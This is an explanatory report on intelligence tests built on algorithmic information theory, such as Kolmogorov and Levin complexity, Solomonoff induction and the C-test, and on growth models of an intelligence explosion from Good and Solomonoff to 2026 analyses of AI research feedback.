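# Complexity-based intelligence tests as a measure of AI progress toward and beyond superintelligence

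## What complexity-based tests measure, and what tracking progress requires

In complexity-based intelligence tests, a problem's difficulty is defined as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This mathematical definition comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. Researchers have designed such tests since the 1990s, and some hope to use the scores to measure how far artificial intelligence has come and how far beyond human ability it might go.

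Ordinary intelligence tests can't track progress far beyond human ability. An IQ of 130 means only that a person scored higher than about 98 per cent of a reference group. An IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the mean, and the bell curve predicts that nobody who has ever lived would score that high. A machine that answered every question correctly would get the same top score as a far more capable one. Many AI benchmarks have a milder form of this problem because people write the questions, check the answers and compare the results with human scores.

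A complexity-based test is supposed to take its scale from the problems themselves. If difficulty is a property of a problem, as weight is a property of a barbell, an examiner can make harder problems indefinitely and state how hard each one is before anyone has solved it. Whether this works depends on what the definition of complexity actually measures.

### Kolmogorov complexity

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates what a short description is with two numbers of a thousand digits each. The first is all 9s, and the second was made by drawing digits at random. Written out, they are the same length. But one line of code can print "9" a thousand times, and that line has some thirty characters, or about 250 bits in the usual encoding of text. The random number has no such shortcut. A program that prints it has to contain the number itself,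 which takes roughly 3,300 bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a chosen universal computer U:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A universal computer can imitate any other computer if given the right instructions. The reference machine is the particular universal computer that determines the count of bits, and a programming language can serve the same purpose.

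Patterned strings are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

No program can compute K for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish those from programs that just need more time. Cleverer methods also fail. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K. A slightly longer program could then use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity of at least two million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and it would be little more than a million bits long, so the string's complexity could not be two million bits.

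Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to get. If a file compressor shrinks x, then the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs x, so K(x) cannot exceed their combined length. But in general, nobody can show that such a bound is close. An ordinary compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program prints them. An examiner may likewise judge an item to be very complex when it has a simple rule that no one has noticed.

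Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, gets round the problem by charging a program for its running time as well as its length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the definition in this form:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + ⌈log t⌉ : U(p) outputs x in at most t steps }

The logarithm is base 2 and the brackets mean rounding up, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit, and a running time of a million steps adds 20 bits.

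The search for Kt(x) is finite because Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. Some program always contains x and copies it out, so, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) points out, Kt(x) is never more than the length of x plus the logarithm of that length plus a constant. If this upper limit is 50 bits, a 30-bit program can only matter if it finishes within 2²⁰ steps, about a million. After that the examiner can stop it without knowing whether it would ever have halted. Only finitely many programs fit within the limit, and each needs to run for only a finite number of steps, so the search ends. It may take very long, because every extra bit in the limit roughly doubles the work, and exact values are practical only for short strings.

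Another option is to fix a time limit in advance and look for the shortest program that meets it, a measure that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents alongside Levin's Kt. Kt doesn't require choosing a limit, which may be part of the reason *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) calls it a popular answer to the uncomputability of K. But Kt is a different quantity from K and should not be treated as an easily computed estimate of it. A string whose only short program runs for a trillion steps is simple by K, while Kt adds forty bits for the time. Counting the time seems better for an intelligence test, because a rule that takes a trillion steps to unfold is hard for any solver.

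### The choice of reference machine

Both measures depend on the computer that runs the programs. A language with a built-in command for prime numbers makes the primes look simpler than a language without one. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov published in 1965. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

| K_U(x) − K_V(x) | ≤ c

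The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U. Any program for V works on U with the interpreter placed in front, so its length grows only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states the result as an optimality claim: among all ways of decoding descriptions, one gives the smallest complexities, up to an additive constant, and any universal machine achieves this.

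An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a file of eight million bits. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that, for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes as the sequence gets longer. But if the string is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the gap between the two complexities "can be literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter accept that some universal machine gives an arbitrarily complex string a complexity of 1, because its designer has in effect built the string into it. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples, and they propose to count only "natural" machines, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They also admit that no agreed machine exists and that the search for the most natural one is circular.

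The constant matters more for shorter strings, and test items are short. A series of twelve letters carries at most about 56 bits, while an interpreter for another language can easily take several hundred. The constant is then larger than anything the examiner wants to measure, and the theorem allows two such series to rank in opposite orders under two sensible languages. The rankings may well agree far more often than the worst case suggests, but someone has to check this empirically for the items in question.

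### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

A common type of test item is a series to continue, which is a prediction task. Solomonoff's 1964 theory connects prediction to program length. If coin flips supply the program for a universal machine, the chance that they produce a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. This weighting is the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter give a hypothesis ν about the source of some data the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. They see this as combining two old maxims, Epicurus's to keep every explanation that fits the facts and William of Ockham's to prefer the simple ones. Every computable hypothesis therefore gets some weight, and simpler ones get more.

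Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction that starts from this prior. In its simplest form, it keeps only the programs whose output agrees with the data so far and, for each possible next symbol, adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict it. M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x, where minimal means having no superfluous bits at the end. The probability that the symbol a comes after x is M(xa) / M(x).

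In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter's treatise, a man walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and wonders what the next number will be. Program A, which counts upwards, and program B, which prints 1 and then the primes, both produce these numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 20 bits long on the reference machine and B is 32.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Next number | Share after 1, 2, 3 |
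|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: count upwards | 20 bits | 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 99.98% |
| B: 1, then the primes | 32 bits | 2⁻³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 | 0.02% |

Both programs print 1, 2, 3, so their relative weight depends only on the prior. A is 12 bits shorter than B, which gives it 4,096 times the weight.

If the next house is number 5, A is ruled out, but B doesn't get all the weight, because other programs also fit. One of them counts upwards and skips 4. If it is 27 bits long, it outweighs B by 32 to 1, and the best guess for the following house is 6 rather than 7. This agrees with ordinary judgement, since a missing number 4 is more plausible than a street numbered with primes. If the following house turned out to be number 7, this program would be ruled out too.

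The example also shows that the answer key depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for the next prime, B could be as short as A, which would make 5 as good an answer as 4.

Given a reference machine, the method predicts very well. If a deterministic program generates a sequence, the probabilities that the method assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most K · ln 2 over the whole infinite run, where K is the sequence's complexity in bits. For a 100-bit rule, the total is at most about 69, equivalent to assigning probability 1 to the wrong symbol 69 times.

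Good prediction and short description go together for a reason that has little to do with universal machines. If a predictor gave a symbol probability q, standard coding methods can store it in about −log₂ q bits. A symbol predicted at 99 per cent takes 0.015 bits, one predicted at 50 per cent takes one bit, and one predicted at 1 per cent takes 6.6. The sum over a sequence is both the length of the compressed file and the predictor's total logarithmic loss, so reducing the loss by one bit shortens the file by one bit. A compressor also implies a forecast, which is the continuation that adds least to the file. Sterkenburg derives a bound on the loss of a weighted mixture of predictors, which exceeds the loss of any member with weight w by at most −log₂ w bits. Under the universal prior, a predictor with a 40-bit description can therefore beat the mixture by at most 40 bits, however long the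 sequence. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg later extended the same weighting from prediction to action, with an idealised agent, AIXI, and a score for agents, Υ.

Sterkenburg doubts that this amounts to a standard for real systems, and two of his points bear on testing. One comes from a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns, built by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because it is not computable. This is useful to an examiner, because every real system fails on some computable sequence, so there will always be unsolved problems to test it on.

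He also points out that, for any actual prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of finite limits under which the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. A claim such as "this system is closer to the ideal than last year's" therefore means nothing until someone specifies the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a gold standard and compare it to perfect chess, which a complete search of the game tree would produce but no computer can achieve. But chess is easy to score because all players accept the same rules, whereas algorithmic information theory has no agreed reference machine.

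### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

The reason to want a scale that continues past human level predates the tests. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

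Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes both this forecast and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The forecast was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, still treats the argument as the basic case for expecting an explosion.

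A superintelligence, in current usage, is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Chalmers calls this process the "singularity" in his reply to commentaries on his article. This report instead uses "technological singularity" for the hypothetical period in which the acceleration makes progress extremely fast or, in some models, formally unbounded, as in Solomonoff's 1985 model.

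### Five requirements for tracking progress

Tracking AI from below human level to well above it, and detecting any acceleration, is harder than ranking the systems of a single year. A test that does this has to meet five requirements.

Tracking progress requires scores that are comparable across years. The reference machine, the method of generating items and the scoring rule must all stay the same, because changing the machine can shift complexities by up to c bits and the weights of the universal prior by a factor of up to 2^c. The items themselves must be replaced, or they will end up in the training data. A scale that only ranks systems can show that this year's system is better than last year's, but not that progress has sped up. To show that, a ten-bit step would have to mean as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which the definition of K does not guarantee.

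The test also needs problems harder than people can solve. Any finite set of items has a highest possible score, and the test cannot distinguish between systems that reach it. Putnam's argument shows that harder problems always exist, but a test needs specific ones with known answers. Complexity-based tests can provide these, because an examiner who generates a series by running a program knows how it continues, even if no person could work it out. The marking could be wrong, though, if a shorter program fits the same series and continues it differently.

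The test must also be valid, meaning that its score should reflect general ability. Psychologists check IQ tests against school marks and performance at work. Skill at finding the rule behind a string of letters may or may not go with skill at proving theorems or running a company. The theory cannot settle this, because it covers all computable problems at once and gives most of the weight to the simplest. Examiners can check scores against outside evidence for systems up to human level, but beyond that they have to assume that scores still reflect general ability.

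A test can be a valid measure of general ability in people and still be useless for machines, because a special-purpose program can pass it without that ability. A person needs some general ability to do well on letter series, but a program may only need to run the examiner's rule generator in reverse. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable learning method rests on restrictive assumptions. This explains why the special-purpose program works so well, since it needs only the assumptions built into the test.

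Finally, the test must be practical to run. K cannot be computed, the time needed to find Kt roughly doubles with each added bit, and a score that averages over very many problems takes a great deal of the tested system's time. This work must be repeated for every new model. It also grows with the difficulty of the items, so the problems hard enough to leave room above human level are the ones whose complexity takes the most computation to establish.

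## 1985: Solomonoff's model of runaway progress

Ray Solomonoff, whose universal prior underlies many of the later tests, also wrote an early mathematical model of the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had already argued for such an explosion in a 1959 report, where he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years to develop and that a machine good enough to start the process might cost $100 million (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2016). Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) described the process in two equations and gave costs and dates for it.

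### The milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into seven milestones, of which only the first had already happened.

| Milestone | Content | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group, the start of modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including what people call creativity and insight | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
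| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | General problem-solving capacity near a human's, in fields such as mathematics and science | a few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
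| G | Many times that capacity | from the equations below |

He considered B the bottleneck, because few people worked on general theory and the commercial success of expert systems was drawing graduate students away from it. Some well-known programs had already failed to reach C. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which did well in several fields, failed to find good rules of thumb for itself.

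Solomonoff's order has not held up well. Language models can read almost any English text, although nobody has produced the general theory that he expected to come first. But he was right that a machine would have to learn the nuances of English from context. He thought that programming them all by hand was too arduous.

### The equations and the infinity point

The forecast for G starts from the price of hardware. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the processing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that the price of computing would keep halving every four years. Over forty years, computing would become about a thousand times cheaper. He thought ten thousand such machines would be enough to match the scientists and engineers who advance computer science. They would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 but 100 million in 2025. Training the first machine would be expensive,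 but its memory could be copied cheaply to the others.

He let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 for the human community at the start. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. The two equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first, spending adds machines to the community, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.1733, so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. Once the machines have doubled the community, x doubles every two years, which lets spending add machines even faster.

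Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves one equation for the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite after a finite time T for any positive R. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". He gave T as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes T less than five times as long.

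R = 1 means spending 100 million dollars a year, which at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. Solomonoff assumed 10 million dollars a year, or R = 0.1. If the process starts in 2025, the infinity point falls in about 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his model produced. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and that the weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past cost reductions had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. But he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within the 11 years, which would reach milestone G. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, quantum mechanics,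 cars, aeroplanes, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

Even the factor of 100 depends on the equations holding until shortly before the infinity point. With R = 0.1, the machines match the human researchers after 5.3 years, and after ten years c is still below 12. It reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point. If progress in computing stalled in the final year, the community would have grown about twelvefold.

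### A simplified form

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the rest of the equation hardly matters. This suggests a simpler equation, which is not in Solomonoff's paper:

dx/dt = k·x²

Here x stands for research capacity in general and no longer for computing power per dollar. The solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

Suppose k·x₀ is 0.1 a year, so that capacity starts by growing at 10 per cent a year. It doubles after 5 years, reaches ten times its starting value after 9, and diverges at 10. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25), so infinitely many fit into ten years. Exponential growth from the same starting rate would have multiplied capacity by only 2.7 in that time.

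In either version, the research capacity that a fixed budget can buy becomes infinite. Solomonoff measured this capacity in human equivalents, based on the processing power of the hardware. His equations do not specify whether a community a hundred times the size would make the same discoveries a hundred times sooner or make discoveries that were impossible before. Marcus Hutter later examined this distinction in his analysis of an intelligence explosion.

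In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts could share everything in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put their thoughts into words. But he proposed no way to measure this gain. Although he listed his own work on learning among the approaches to milestone B, he did not use program length to measure progress in his forecast.

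### Objections

Physical limits prevent progress from actually reaching infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a region of space can contain to about 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach also grows no faster than the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. These limits are too remote to rule out hundredfold growth.

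A better reason for caution is that curves of this kind have failed before. Sandberg reports that several researchers fitted human population size to C/(T − t), the same curve as the simplified form above. They claimed a good fit to the historical data, but the population has departed from the curve since 1970. He does not think a mathematical singularity discredits a model. The equations of gravity also have singularities, which mark where the theory stops applying. He thinks a growth model's plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and present.

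Solomonoff's second equation does poorly by that standard. In it, a constant number of researchers improves computing by a constant percentage each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research, because ideas become harder to find.

Diminishing returns do not necessarily remove the infinity point. If each researcher's percentage contribution halves each time x quadruples, then with R = 0.1 the infinity point comes after about 26 years instead of 11. It disappears only if the contribution falls at least as fast as x rises, because money buys more machines as well as better ones. Sandberg describes the same effect in economic growth models, where technology and capital together can produce an explosion that neither would produce alone.

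Research that has to wait for experiments is harder to fit into Solomonoff's model. When c reaches 100 in the model, the price of computing halves every 15 days, but making a chip takes months and building a factory takes years. AI research has a similar constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Without enough computing power to test their ideas, additional machine researchers may contribute little.

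They also show how progress can stall when AI speeds up only part of the work. If two necessary processes use the same amount of computing power, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, to model the common observation that such agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

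### Later versions

In *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (2013), J. Storrs Hall described Solomonoff's model as arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity. He re-examined the milestones with 25 more years of experience and offered a revised version of the model. Others had made similar forecasts in the meantime. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated that the singularity would come in 2021, based on hardware that speeds up its own improvement (AI Impacts, *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*).

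Hall's earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (2007), bears on the step from E to F. Hall argued that one machine of ordinary human intelligence would not start an unlimited loop of self-improvement, because an individual can get stuck in a wrong way of thinking, while a scientific community can try many and keep the ones that work. Hall concluded that the machines would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community, so any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined.

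This supports Solomonoff's decision to model a community. But Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs in which AI was widely useful. He was more optimistic than Solomonoff about hardware, expecting computers to become a thousand times faster at the same cost in ten years rather than forty. If computing power doubles every year, Solomonoff's equations reach the infinity point in about 4 years instead of 11.

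### Whether the feedback is strong enough in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress, which they define as acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Whether progress accelerates in this way depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets one per cent better. Growth slows down if the elasticity is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. In the simplified form of Solomonoff's model, the elasticity is 2.

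In Solomonoff's model, machines make hardware cheaper, so a steady budget buys more of it. Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation instead holds computing power fixed and considers only whether better algorithms produce AI that finds still better algorithms. They also model a feedback loop through investment, but they expect it to be slower and do not estimate its strength.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past data that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at the same rate, roughly threefold a year. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if each additional point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

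Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain below 9 per cent.

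But 9 per cent is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come over the last nine points, the gain per point would already meet the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress might also accelerate in only a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term, because AI learns most easily where answers are simple to check, as in software and mathematics. A test of such problems could then show explosive progress while broader abilities improved slowly.

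The shape of a capability graph also depends on the scale. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the ECI would rise in a straight line, by about 7 points a year. For their calculation, the economists define capability as the exponential of the index, so the same progress would multiply capability more than a thousandfold every year, and the graph would be a steep exponential. Their threshold for acceleration in algorithms is the same on both scales.

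## 1997 to 2003: Tests of compression and sequence completion

In the late 1990s, two pairs of researchers independently built intelligence tests based on algorithmic information theory. In Australia, Dowe and Hajek (1997, 1998) added compression to the Turing test. In Spain, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado (1998) wrote letter-series items and computed their difficulty in advance. In 2003, a student's program did well enough on both IQ tests and the Spanish letter-series items to cast doubt on what either could measure in a machine.

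### Adding compression to the Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a judge hold typed conversations with a person and a machine. If the judge could not tell them apart, the machine would count as thinking. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reported that few researchers had yet heard of an alternative. But Turing's test is pass-or-fail, with no score, and a machine far above human level would have to hide its abilities to pass.

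Dowe and Hajek kept the conversation but also required the machine to "have a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", as quoted in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003).

This condition rules out conversation by rote. A machine could in principle store a table of replies to everything a judge might type. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different strings of ten words, and even if only one in a billion makes sense, the table needs 10²¹ entries. A program of ordinary size that converses equally well must exploit regularities in language. The judge can use the size of the program to distinguish the two kinds of machine, which the conversation alone doesn't allow.

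The other reason for the condition was the importance of induction, the step from evidence to a general theory. IQ tests examine memory, deduction and induction, and Sanghi and Dowe consider induction perhaps the most impressive. They point out that people count Newton, Darwin and Einstein among the great minds because of the theories they inferred.

The Minimum Message Length (MML) principle, which Wallace and Boulton published in 1968, connects induction to compression. It imagines sending data to someone in a message with two parts. The first part states a theory H, and the second encodes the data D on the assumption that H is true. The best theory is the one that minimises

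length(H) + length(D given H)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 coin tosses come up heads. With made-up but plausible lengths for stating each theory, the messages compare as follows.

| Theory | Bits to state the theory | Bits for the data, given the theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| The coin lands heads 90% of the time | 12 | 469 | 481 |
| The tosses were exactly this list | 1,002 | 0 | 1,002 |

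Stating the coin's bias takes ten extra bits but shortens the encoded data by 531 bits. A list of the tosses fits the data perfectly, but it saves nothing and doesn't help predict the next toss. The shortest program, whose length defines K(x), may mix rule and data, but a two-part message states the theory separately, so an examiner can see what the test-taker inferred.

It is less clear how an examiner would apply this to a machine. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the addition as a set of compression exercises, which an examiner could mark by counting bits. The wording quoted above is more demanding, because someone has to look inside the machine to find out how it represents a subject. The title of the 1998 paper accordingly calls the extension "non-behavioural". An examiner can measure the size of a program but not the size of whatever a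 human brain uses in its place, so this version does not allow the comparison with people that the exercises would. Researchers later dropped the conversation and scored programs by how far they compress text.

Dowe and Hajek also saw a way to make the Turing test harder without limit. Judging the test takes intelligence too, so an examiner can test a machine on how well it judges, then on how well it judges other judges, and so on. Sanghi and Dowe compare this to writing a good academic paper, refereeing papers well and choosing good referees for a journal. The series ranks the tests by difficulty but does not measure how much harder each test is than the one before, and someone competent still has to mark the answers.

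### How the C-test works

The C-test (C stands for comprehension) uses letter series like those in IQ tests instead of conversation. Psychologists normally measure an item's difficulty by trying it on people, but Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado computed it from the item itself.

To build a C-test, an examiner chooses a reference machine and searches for the program with the lowest Kt that prints a given series. Kt is Levin's measure of complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. The lowest Kt is the difficulty of the series, h. The examiner then draws the same number of series at random from each level of difficulty (Hernández-Orallo, 2015, *C-tests revisited*).

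Some series have to be thrown out because their continuation is ambiguous. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, gives the example 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The trick is easy to see when the formula is rewritten as

2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)

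The second term is zero for the first four values of k, and changing the 2 in front of it can give the fifth number any value. The only reason to prefer 10 is that its rule is simpler.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado therefore kept a series only if one explanation was clearly simpler than any rival and covered the whole series by a rule, without a list of exceptions. They called intelligence "the ability of explanatory compression", meaning the ability to find explanations of this kind.

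The gap in complexity between the best explanation and its rivals makes the correct answer less dependent on the choice of reference machine. If the best rule is five units less complex than the next, another machine can change the correct answer only by shifting their relative complexity by at least five units. The gap doesn't protect the difficulty value, which changes whenever the best rule's complexity does.

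Hernández-Orallo gives these items as examples:

| Difficulty h | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The easiest item takes every third letter of the alphabet. The item of difficulty 12, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _", alternates between two runs of letters. The letters in the odd places (a, z, y, x) move backwards through the alphabet one at a time, wrapping from a to z. Those in the even places (a, c, e) move forward two at a time. The missing eighth letter belongs to the second run, so the answer is g. A program for this series needs two starting letters, two step sizes and a loop that prints from each run in turn, while a program for the easiest item needs only one starting letter and one step size.

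One way to solve the hardest item is to build the series from blocks: c a b, d b c c, e c d d d. Each new block moves every letter of the previous block forward by one place in the alphabet and repeats the last letter one more time.

In these items, the program that generates the letters is also the rule that the test-taker has to find, so a single number measures the complexity of both the problem and its solution. Hernández-Orallo points out that the two can differ in interactive tasks, because a complex environment may have a simple winning strategy. For example, a casino can offer dozens of elaborate games, but the best strategy is not to bet. He proposes measuring the difficulty of such tasks by the length of the shortest strategy that does well enough.

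### Combining the item scores

The total score adds up the share of items solved at each level of difficulty, from 1 to a maximum H:

I = Σ hᵉ × (share of items solved at difficulty h)

The examiner chooses the exponent e. With e = 0, all levels count equally, and with e = 1, each level counts in proportion to its difficulty. Suppose one person solves every item at levels 7 and 8 and none above, while another solves half the items at each level from 7 to 10. With e = 0, both score 2. With e = 1, the first scores 7 + 8 = 15 and the second scores (7 + 8 + 9 + 10)/2 = 17.

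Weighting by the universal prior would tend to give easy items more weight. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) thinks an examiner would want hard items to count for more, or at least all levels to count the same. With equal weights for each level, someone who solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as high as someone who solves everything up to difficulty 10.

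This makes the scores easy to read but does not show that the first person is twice as able. If h is in bits, a blind search through all programs takes about twice as long for each extra level, so ten more levels take about a thousand times as long. The test also has a maximum score, 8 points for levels 7 to 14 with equal weights, which an examiner can raise by adding levels.

### The trial on people

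Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the test to people, using items of difficulty 7 to 14. They chose this range because items below 7 seemed trivial to them and items above 14 seemed very hard. The share of correct answers fell as the computed difficulty rose. Hernández-Orallo later observed that the easiest and hardest levels did little to distinguish people from one another.

The fall in correct answers is notable because the difficulty values were calculated from programs, without any human data, yet predicted which items people would find hard. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the complexity value as basically the number of instructions in the shortest program. For programs of about ten instructions, the choice of reference machine could change the order of the items, so the agreement with human results is the best evidence that the chosen machine was sensible.

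The same people also took IQ tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the two sets of scores "strongly correlated". They don't give the number of people or the size of the correlation, and they concede "the limitations of an amateur experimentation procedure". The trial suggests that the C-test ranks people roughly as IQ tests do. But they also note that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ, so this is weak evidence that the C-test captures what intelligence is.

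### The Perl program of 2003

Pritika Sanghi, a third-year undergraduate at Monash University, wrote a program to take IQ tests for a project that took a quarter of a semester. The program had about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most IQ tests use a few types of question. The program identified each question's type by looking for keywords and then applied a routine written for that type.

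For number series, the program checked a few common patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. It also handled some combinations of these. In the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, the differences are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which follow the Fibonacci rule, so the next difference is 13 and the answer is 32.

For word questions, it searched its list. In one question, the test-taker must find two letters that complete a word beginning with "wi" and start a word ending in "nt". "Se" works (wise, sent), but so do "re" (wire, rent) and "de" (wide, dent). The C-test was carefully designed to exclude this kind of ambiguity.

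Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by rewriting most questions by hand in a format it could read. For questions it could not take at all, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Eight tests by Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
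| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 |

Eight of the twelve scores were above 100, the average for people. The program did well on tests that focused on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language. The gap of more than 50 points between its best and worst scores is a concern because IQ tests are supposed to measure the same thing. Sanghi and Dowe thought a program's score should ideally not depend on which test it took.

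The C-test also failed to expose the program's limits. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report, without giving figures, that the program solved some highly complex items and could score slightly better than people overall. They call this a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan, but add that the mathematical link between series items and the theory of induction still holds.

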